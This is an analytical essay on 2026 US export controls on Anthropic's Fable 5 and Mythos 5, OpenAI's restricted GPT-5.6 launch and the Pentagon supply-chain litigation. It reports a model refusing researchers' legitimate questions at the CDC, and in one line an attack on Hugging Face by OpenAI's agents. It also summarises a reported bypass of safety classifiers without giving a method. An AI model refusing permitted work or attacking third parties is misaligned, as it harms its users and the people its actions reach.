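Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They use the same model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like attempted cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend computer systems. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

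Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic three days after the launch. He told the company to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. He cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but gave no basis for concluding that the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. The company could not check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing them,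 also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that weekend asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. Wingrove and Metz report that Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, joined the talks with Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. Lutnick sent his first letter to Amodei and the next two to Brown.

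| | Letter of 12 June | Letter of 26 June | Letter of 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Licence required for access by any foreign national | No change | No licence required |
| Mythos 5 | Licence required for access by any foreign national | No licence required for listed organisations and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's foreign staff | No licence required |
| What Commerce could still do | Keep the order in force "until further notice" | Change the list "at any time" | Reimpose controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

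The letter of 26 June had an annex naming the organisations that could use Mythos 5 again, so for four days the government was in effect choosing the customers of an American software product individually. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the risks and had promised to work with the government on standards for releases. He did not explain how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns, or how an organisation could get onto the list.

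To get the controls lifted on 30 June, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. It restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's final letter has no criteria for bringing the controls back, and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal if he brings them back. The detailed terms of the promises are also secret, so Anthropic may find it hard to prove that it has kept them.

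Anthropic's public account of the deal, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), goes further than the three promises. The company commits to giving officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, lending staff to government testers, setting up teams for shared government priorities and supplying "a significant compute allocation" for government research. Early access and quick reporting of jailbreaks address the danger that officials had raised. Free computing power for government research has less to do with that danger and looks more like a way to win goodwill. But Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and had wanted closer cooperation before the order, so it might have offered some of this anyway.

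### Two accounts of the trigger

Both sides agree that researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic confirms that the researchers worked for Amazon. The two sides disagree about how much harm the method could do and whether Anthropic took it seriously. According to David Sacks, officials turned to export law only after Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cites anonymous sources as saying that officials may also have worried about a China-linked group reaching Mythos through the flaw. That concern would explain why Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, but nobody has confirmed that officials had it.

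Anthropic says that when it tried to reproduce Amazon's findings with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic tested did the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models on the market.

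This is strong evidence about the examples in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the method, which might have worked on more dangerous requests that the researchers had not tried. Anthropic says the method did not work on such requests. The company had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a margin for error, and it believes the method got only requests within that margin past the classifiers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in defending its product.

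In the following weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary programmers. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and called both extraordinarily strong. If they thought that of the old safeguards, the order is harder to justify. The centre is part of the department that issued the order, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, but the account of its opinion comes from Anthropic.

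The two accounts can be reconciled. Officials may have asked for a repair on Friday afternoon, and Anthropic may have declined to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a flaw it considered minor. The new classifier shows that a repair was possible, but if it took days or weeks to train, Anthropic could have met a demand for an immediate repair only by withdrawing the model. A columnist at the legal site Lawfare criticised the company's handling of the matter, and advised it to "just say yes!" when officials ask it to reassess its guardrails.

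Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June about the events leading up to the order. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Representative Sam Liccardo's office, they asked when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether they had shown it the facts, and whether the company had been given a chance to fix the problem before the order. They also asked whether Commerce had tested every developer's models against the same standard. With those answers, outsiders could judge Sacks's claim that the order was a last resort.

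In June there was no agreed standard for rating the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score each jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The June dispute was largely about the first point. Anthropic would have scored the flaw close to zero on it, while Sacks spoke of a cyber weapon.

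### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown set out. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers foreign military intelligence, lets the department send is-informed letters. It had sent such letters before, but lawyers found this one novel for three reasons.

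**A model as technology.** Export law covers goods, software and "technology", which it defines as information needed to develop, produce or use another controlled item, such as a blueprint for a missile engine. Commerce had come closest to controlling AI models in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule on model weights that the Trump administration never enforced. In June 2026 Lutnick applied controls to the models themselves, without identifying any item that they are needed to develop, produce or use.

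Rozenshtein suggests filling the gap by arguing that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count as information needed to use attack software, and so as technology. But this argument covers only the dangerous answers. To justify banning foreigners from the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block those answers, which was in dispute. A control on the weights would fit the law better, because someone who obtains them can run a copy of the model. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so such a control would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign researchers.

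**Remote access as an export.** When a customer in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send a question to Anthropic's servers and get an answer back, but the model stays on the servers. In June, Commerce's website still carried its advisory opinions that such use of cloud software is not an export. The June letter relied on both provisions to control exports, re-exports and transfers. If remote use is none of these, neither provision supports applying the order to ordinary customers.

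Section 744.22(b) concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign person, even a Canadian accountant or a Norwegian student. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported skill at cyberattack gives some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but say it is unprecedented to require licences for all foreigners on that basis, regardless of country or purpose. Commerce might reply that a narrower order would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agent can open an account from Norway. That argument has some force, but it would also justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service useful to a spy.

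The worldwide reach looks easier to defend under section 4817, which concerns a technology rather than a particular foreign user. But the section requires consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and the four House members asked whether the department had completed both. Anthropic had launched the models only three days earlier, which left little time for public notice. Commerce could argue that interim controls exist for cases that cannot wait, but it would then have to explain when the interim period ends and the procedure begins.

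A court might still have upheld the order. Judges often defer to the executive on national security, and Rozenshtein, who is critical of the order, thought its legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Mayer Brown also mentions a more public alternative, in which Commerce would have identified the technical features that worried it and listed them in its category for newly controlled items. Every developer could then have seen which models were affected. According to Just Security, however, an administration that rejects broader safety rules for AI may have no tool left except private letters to individual companies.

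### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government over the order on 23 June in the federal trial court in Washington, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The American company, based in San Jose, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and it relied on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion's lawyers argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. They asked the judge to annul the order and planned to request an injunction during the case.

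Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion then dropped the suit. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on that question, so Commerce has no adverse ruling to overcome if it uses the same two provisions again.

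Anthropic was not a party to Legion's case, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in two other courts. When asked about the suit, it pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for helping to resolve the matter. It had good reason to negotiate, because talks restored its models in 18 days and a lawsuit could have taken months. But if negotiation is always faster, the developers with the most at stake will rarely ask a court whether the power is lawful. Dean Ball raised this problem while the dispute was still recent, in a post quoted by Zvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*: "Who, outside the labs, has standing to bring such suits?" Legion may have been a suitable plaintiff, but only while the order was in force.

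### An executive order that disclaims licensing

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of new models. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump had planned to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. In the version he signed, Trump stated that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

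This disclaimer covers only that section of Trump's order, so in legal terms Lutnick did not contradict the president when he used the export statute on 12 June. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called Trump's order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the review process it set up.

OpenAI was the next developer to launch a major model, introducing GPT-5.6, a series of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna, on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned for listed organisations. OpenAI said that it had previewed the models for the government and that, at the government's request, it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners". Bloomberg counted 20 partners with access through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Stack. Chief executive Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" on social media and said OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone that day.

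Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part, but Wingrove and Metz report that the government approved them. If it did, officials had a veto over OpenAI's customers much like the one Lutnick held over Mythos 5. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI then released the models widely.

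Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that the government was applying a new policy to the whole industry rather than singling Anthropic out. One more case is limited evidence of a policy, but it weakens the theory that officials acted in June only out of dislike for Anthropic, since OpenAI was on much better terms with them. The Foundation for American Innovation argued on the day of the preview that the executive order had in effect set up an involuntary approval system.

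That description fits the weeks from 12 June to 8 July fairly well. Two leading developers could not sell their newest models freely until officials were satisfied. But an applicant for a normal licence can read the criteria, demand a decision and challenge a refusal. OpenAI had no refusal to challenge, because officials had formally made only a request. It is also unclear what officials would have done if OpenAI had said no.

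### Why OpenAI complied

One explanation is that OpenAI changed its launch out of fear, two weeks after the government forced a competitor to take its best models off the market. Wingrove and Metz describe OpenAI as acting "under pressure". OpenAI also publicly objected to the arrangement, saying it should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. This objection supports the explanation, since companies rarely complain in public about precautions they believe in.

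The formula for concessions gives a rough idea of how likely a government order would have had to seem for OpenAI to comply on financial grounds. The request delayed the broad launch by at least 12 days. The calculation assumes that every day of lost sales costs the same, the preview earns nothing and no court intervenes. If OpenAI expected an order to last 18 days, as Anthropic's did, complying would make financial sense only if refusing raised the chance of an order by more than 67 percentage points (12 ÷ 18). If it expected an order to last 60 days, that threshold would fall to 20 points.

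On 26 June OpenAI could not know that Commerce would free Fable 5 four days later. Fable 5 had been off the market for two weeks with no end date, so OpenAI had reason to fear a long order. The preview also brought in some money, and customers would probably resent losing a model they already used more than waiting for a new one. Moderate worry would therefore have been enough to make OpenAI choose a preview, without any explicit threat.

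OpenAI also seems to have shared officials' general concern about cyberattacks, but without accepting that this launch needed a delay. It said it had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in its protections and had tightened them for sensitive cyber requests. Developers do sometimes limit a release because of this danger. In April, Anthropic shared the first Mythos model with only a small group, explaining that the model was too good at finding software flaws to distribute more widely. OpenAI instead gave the government's request as the reason for its limit, and Altman said the company had been ready to launch openly.

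A commercial motive is harder to find in June. OpenAI had a rare chance to win Anthropic's customers while Fable 5 was offline, and a company looking for quick sales would have pushed for an open release. OpenAI gave up part of that chance with a limited preview. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, a week before officials cleared the broad launch of GPT-5.6.

The longer-term commercial case is better. OpenAI said the limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability" while it worked with the administration on the new framework and a "repeatable process" for later models. A company that helps to design such a process can steer it towards tests that it already passes, and can expect officials to treat its next model more favourably. But OpenAI had to comply to get these benefits because officials could delay its releases, so its commercial motive and its fear both came from that power.

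The order of events and OpenAI's own words are better explained by fear of refusing than by agreement about the danger. The hope of influence may also have encouraged it to cooperate. Internal messages could overturn that reading, for example if they showed that OpenAI's safety staff asked for a delay before officials did. Sacks had said publicly that the export order followed Anthropic's refusal of a request. His account is contested, but it gave OpenAI an example of what could follow a refusal. The example is an imperfect guide to what OpenAI risked, because Anthropic's case concerned a model already on sale and a reported flaw in its safeguards.

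### A framework that few developers have seen

The repeatable process was supposed to come from the framework that Trump had ordered for 1 August. A few days before the deadline, companies still did not know how the review would work, which models it would cover or whether it was truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). The White House then announced that it had met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

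The White House showed the framework to a selected group of technology companies that month. It generally left out smaller firms and developers of open models, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). In September the advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a coalition of more than 25 organisations from the left and the right that asked the White House to publish the text. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers.

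A developer that has read the framework can prepare its evidence months before a launch. A smaller competitor that has not read it may not know that its model is covered until an official calls. It also cannot tell whether a request is unusual, so it has little basis for refusing one.

The framework was still unpublished when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) came out on 13 October, and it does not appear to have been published since. Adam Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a developer in the programme may still share a model with foreign governments. The last question could matter a good deal to Britain's AI Security Institute, which lost access to two models in June.

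The secrecy makes releases after July much harder to interpret than GPT-5.6. Newer models have come out since then, including OpenAI's Astra, but neither the developer nor the government has to reveal whether a review took place. A smooth launch might mean that officials left the developer alone, or that the developer had quietly made every change they wanted. In June and July, outsiders learned about the government's role mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to complain. Companies will have less reason to disclose that role if the new process runs smoothly for them.

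### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September appears to move away from licensing. Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a one-page document with no formal means of enforcement. The companies promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and to stop the models from breaking into computer systems. None of these promises requires the government to approve a release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a shift from June's government scrutiny to what Trump called "self-policing".

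The accord is evidence against the view that the administration has been steadily building a licensing system. Officials who wanted one could have asked the six companies to accept government approval as a condition of the accord, and apparently they did not. But officials still have all the powers they used in June. Commerce can still send an is-informed letter, it has kept the right to reimpose controls on Anthropic, and the unpublished framework remains in place.

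The companies have also given officials new occasions to judge them. At a White House meeting on 3 December, they agreed to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reports. The companies write those standards themselves, so a cautious developer may well ask the task force what it wants included.

Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), he has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and it will probably compel executives to testify and hand over documents. There are good reasons to investigate, including the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. No report suggests that Ferguson has offered leniency to companies that keep to the accord. But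 a signatory that missed a voluntary deadline would have to explain itself to a group that includes him, and it may meet the deadline to avoid the risk that a miss would influence his investigation.

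## The supply-chain designation in two courts

Commerce withdrew the June export order before any judge could rule on it. The Pentagon kept defending its March designations of Anthropic, and two federal courts eventually decided whether they were lawful. The government may drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but it may not punish a company for criticising the government. The company loses business either way, so a developer that fears punishment needs a court to determine which of these the government is doing before most of the harm is done.

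### Two limits on military use

Judge Rita Lin set out the history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding that they should. Those limits were in place when the Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

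In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto over the military. In January he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

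Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, exchanged draft terms by email for three months. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei in person to accept the department's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

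The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

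### What each statute covers

Hegseth used two statutes. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of title 10, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to break into the military's classified networks, according to Lawfare. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) says that the newer one, FASCSA (section 4713 of title 41), gives a company 60 days to challenge an exclusion.

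| | Section 3252 | FASCSA, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Harms covered include | Sabotage and other ways to subvert a national security system | Sabotage, taking data and other ways to manipulate a product or the information on it |
| Who may exclude a supplier | The Defense Department | Executive agencies generally |
| Court that ruled | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
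| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

A foreign supplier that hides a back door in a router would meet both definitions. An American supplier that openly tells the army what its product will not do is a harder case. That company is hard to call an adversary, but it is certainly a person, and its product may fail to do something the army wants. The Washington judges disagreed over whether that is enough.

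Before using section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Under FASCSA, officials must normally notify the supplier before they exclude it.

### The test for retaliation

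A company that claims retaliation under the First Amendment has to show that its speech was protected, that officials did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for what they did. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech, but proving that it lawfully could have is not enough.

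Suppose a caterer criticises the mayor in the local newspaper and also serves a lunch that makes several guests ill. The city then cancels the caterer's contract. The lunch alone would be sufficient grounds, but the city has to prove that it would have cancelled the contract even without the criticism. If it kept another caterer after a similar lunch, a judge would have good reason to doubt that.

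Officials have more freedom when the government acts as an employer or a customer. In those cases judges use the Pickering framework, from a 1968 Supreme Court case, to weigh the speech against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that the framework did not apply to Anthropic, because the government was not acting as a customer when it told private companies whom to trade with. She added that the government would have lost under the framework too.

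### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied heavily on what officials had written. When he announced the designation, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and of "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum gave several reasons why the risk had grown, including that Anthropic had begun engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

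The timing also supported Anthropic's case. Lin found no sign that the department had raised a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. Officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security, and Michael kept trying to close a deal after calling the company an unacceptable threat.

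The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if speech had been the problem. Lin answered that the department had accepted the two limits for two years. She thought officials had bargained privately over the contract while publicly punishing the company for its criticism.

Lin's order also addresses the technical case for the designation. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic provided undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the model is on the department's systems, and that the department tests each new model before using it. Government lawyers then stopped relying on Michael's claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. But they conceded that Anthropic's models were no riskier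 than other opaque AI models, so the only difference between Anthropic and its rivals was that officials said they didn't trust it.

Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about access if officials had shown it the memorandum first. Lin therefore found that the department had also violated due process, the constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond. The government had not shown that the matter was too urgent for either.

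She then found that the designation did not fit section 3252, because she read the section as aimed at covert acts and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had sent six identical letters to congressional committees without discussing any milder measure. Under the department's own rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

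Lin set the designation aside and said she would issue a permanent injunction. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to choose another AI supplier.

Section 3252 might have prevented Lin from deciding any of this. It lets the department limit disclosure of its reasons, and if the department does so, federal courts cannot review its actions under that authority. An analysis in Lawfare describes several ways around this bar. Lin did not have to test them, because the government had filed its entire record publicly. An official who did limit disclosure could make a similar case much harder to bring.

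### The appeals court's ruling

The Washington appeals court upheld the FASCSA designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable and that national security was a reason to resolve any ambiguity in the statute in the government's favour, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary. They also held that a product can be a supply-chain risk under FASCSA even if its maker means no harm.

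This reading made Anthropic's lack of access to its deployed models much less important. According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could itself constrain military operations. An official could therefore worry that Claude would refuse an order even if nobody at Anthropic intervened.

The majority pointed to two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents and given them little weight. In her account, the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned a military use in a conversation with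 a software supplier. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael himself wrote in a memorandum that the existing terms clearly permitted the use.

These incidents are poor evidence of sabotage, which Lin was looking for, but better evidence that a model might refuse a legitimate request, which was the majority's concern. But a refusal by the commercial version is weak evidence of how the version built for national security users would behave, unless both were trained to refuse the same things.

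The majority found that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the department had acted against the company, but saw no connection between the two. In its view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. The majority had taken a similar view in April, when its interim order described the refusal as the impetus for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

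The department had not given the advance notice that FASCSA requires. The majority called this a harmless error, meaning one that made no difference to the result. It found no violation of due process, because the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and let the company contest it afterwards. That review was slow. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records a letter of 4 June, three months after the designation took effect, in which Anthropic told the court that it had received the department's decision on reconsideration.

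Lin had refused to excuse the missing steps under section 3252, since fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind. The two courts' different ideas of the risk may help explain this. If officials fear a back door, the company can show them that there isn't one, but an explanation from Anthropic won't remove the risk that Claude's training will make it refuse. Advance notice might still have led to a milder solution, such as testing Claude on the military tasks that worried officials.

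Judge Karen Henderson dissented and would have found the designation unlawful, because she read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252. At the May hearing, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

### Why the same facts gave opposite results

The courts applied different statutes, which explains much of the difference between their rulings. The appeals court did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. An official who can choose between the two statutes will now prefer FASCSA. The National Law Review notes that the ruling could turn FASCSA into a tool against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. Almost every AI model refuses some requests, so on this reading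 many developers could meet the legal condition for designation.

The judges also differed in how much they deferred to Hegseth. Lin compared his stated reasons with the emails, the dates and the government's later arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Katsas and Rao questioned at the May hearing whether the court could legally second-guess him. If judges ask only whether a reasonable secretary could have seen a risk, a designation made from a bad motive can survive review as long as the official has a good argument for it.

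Neither difference settles the free-speech claim, because the First Amendment applies whichever statute an official uses. When they considered that claim, the courts disagreed about why the department acted.

The two courts were judging somewhat different conduct, however. Lin considered Trump's order to every agency, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the section 3252 designation together. The appeals court considered Anthropic's exclusion from the Defense Department's supply chain under FASCSA. After Lin's ruling, the government told the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). A refused contract term is a plausible reason to keep Claude out of military contracts, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why a boot maker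 could not buy it.

But Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day and on the same evidence, so it would be strange if he was punishing a critic with one and merely choosing a supplier with the other. His ultimatum of 24 February is the best evidence for the appeals court's view. He demanded a contract term, and nothing in Lin's account of the meeting suggests that he asked Amodei to stop talking to the press. The ultimatum also weakens one of Lin's arguments. She inferred from the government's distrust of Anthropic that the company could not have avoided punishment by accepting the terms, but Hegseth had offered not to punish it if it accepted them.

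Michael's memorandum is the best evidence for Lin's view. It counts hostility in the press as part of the security risk, and an official who only wanted a different supplier had no reason to do that. The department's choice to keep OpenAI, whose limits appear similar, also supports her view.

Anthropic would probably have avoided the designation by accepting the contract, and its public criticism probably made the government's response harsher. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore most convincing for the measures that went beyond military purchasing. The evidence about motive is more evenly balanced for the exclusion from military contracts alone.

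An ordinary decision to stop buying Claude would have been easier to defend. *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, from Bloomberg Government, reports that Lin wrote in March that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command. The government's best answer is that contractors could still have used Claude in their work for the military. Lin cited a procurement rule that restricts subcontracts with suppliers the government has barred, but the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and Claude may well count as one. The department might therefore have needed a stronger measure to keep Claude out of contractors' military work, though not out of their other business.

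Lin also had unusually candid evidence, because Hegseth had expressed his anger publicly before his staff wrote the justification. An official who said nothing in public and signed a careful memorandum would be much harder to catch, even for a judge willing to look behind the stated reasons. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

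### How long the courts took

| Date in 2026 | Days after the determination of 3 March | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 6 | Anthropic goes to both courts |
| 26 March | 23 | Lin suspends the section 3252 designation and the wider bans |
| 8 April | 36 | The appeals court refuses to suspend the FASCSA designation |
| 19 May | 77 | The appeals court hears argument |
| 27 August | 177 | Lin's final ruling |
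| 25 September | 206 | The appeals court's ruling |

The interim rulings mattered more to Anthropic's business than the final ones, because Lin's March injunction prevented most of the losses the company expected. Before the injunction, more than 100 corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

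The appeals judges saw the stakes differently, and in their April order weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Their order refusing a suspension was four pages long, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, while Lin's order granting one was 43 pages.

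They did agree to hear the case quickly, and held the argument within six weeks. Their decision took another 129 days, partly because they twice asked for more written arguments. By mid-June the department had already moved most of its AI work to other suppliers. Its deadline for ending the remaining work with Anthropic was 30 September, five days after the ruling. A win would mainly have given Anthropic back the right to compete for business that had gone elsewhere.

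In terms of the formula for concessions, a court removed much of the threatened loss from the wider bans but very little of the loss from military sales. Since military sales were a small part of Anthropic's revenue, the courts protected the company fairly well overall. This is evidence that lawsuits don't always come too late. But the protection depended on one judge acting within 17 days of the filing, and the same speed would have helped little against the June export order. If Anthropic had sued over that order on the first day and won an injunction just as quickly, it would have got its models back only one day earlier than it did.

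Trade associations told Lin that government contractors feared being treated the same way without any findings or process. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* reports that a source in the contracting industry told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW in April that firms worried about losing work over past public positions. In the Washington case, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and several technology associations filed their own. The docket lists no brief from a rival frontier developer in its own name. This is only weak evidence of developer capture, because companies often leave such briefs to their trade associations.

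### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision by three of its judges, a step called rehearing en banc. According to Foretek, the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question. That is hard to accept, because the ruling lets agencies exclude a supplier that means no harm.

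The request was still undecided on 20 November, 262 days after Hegseth's determination. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent gives her colleagues a reason to reconsider the case.

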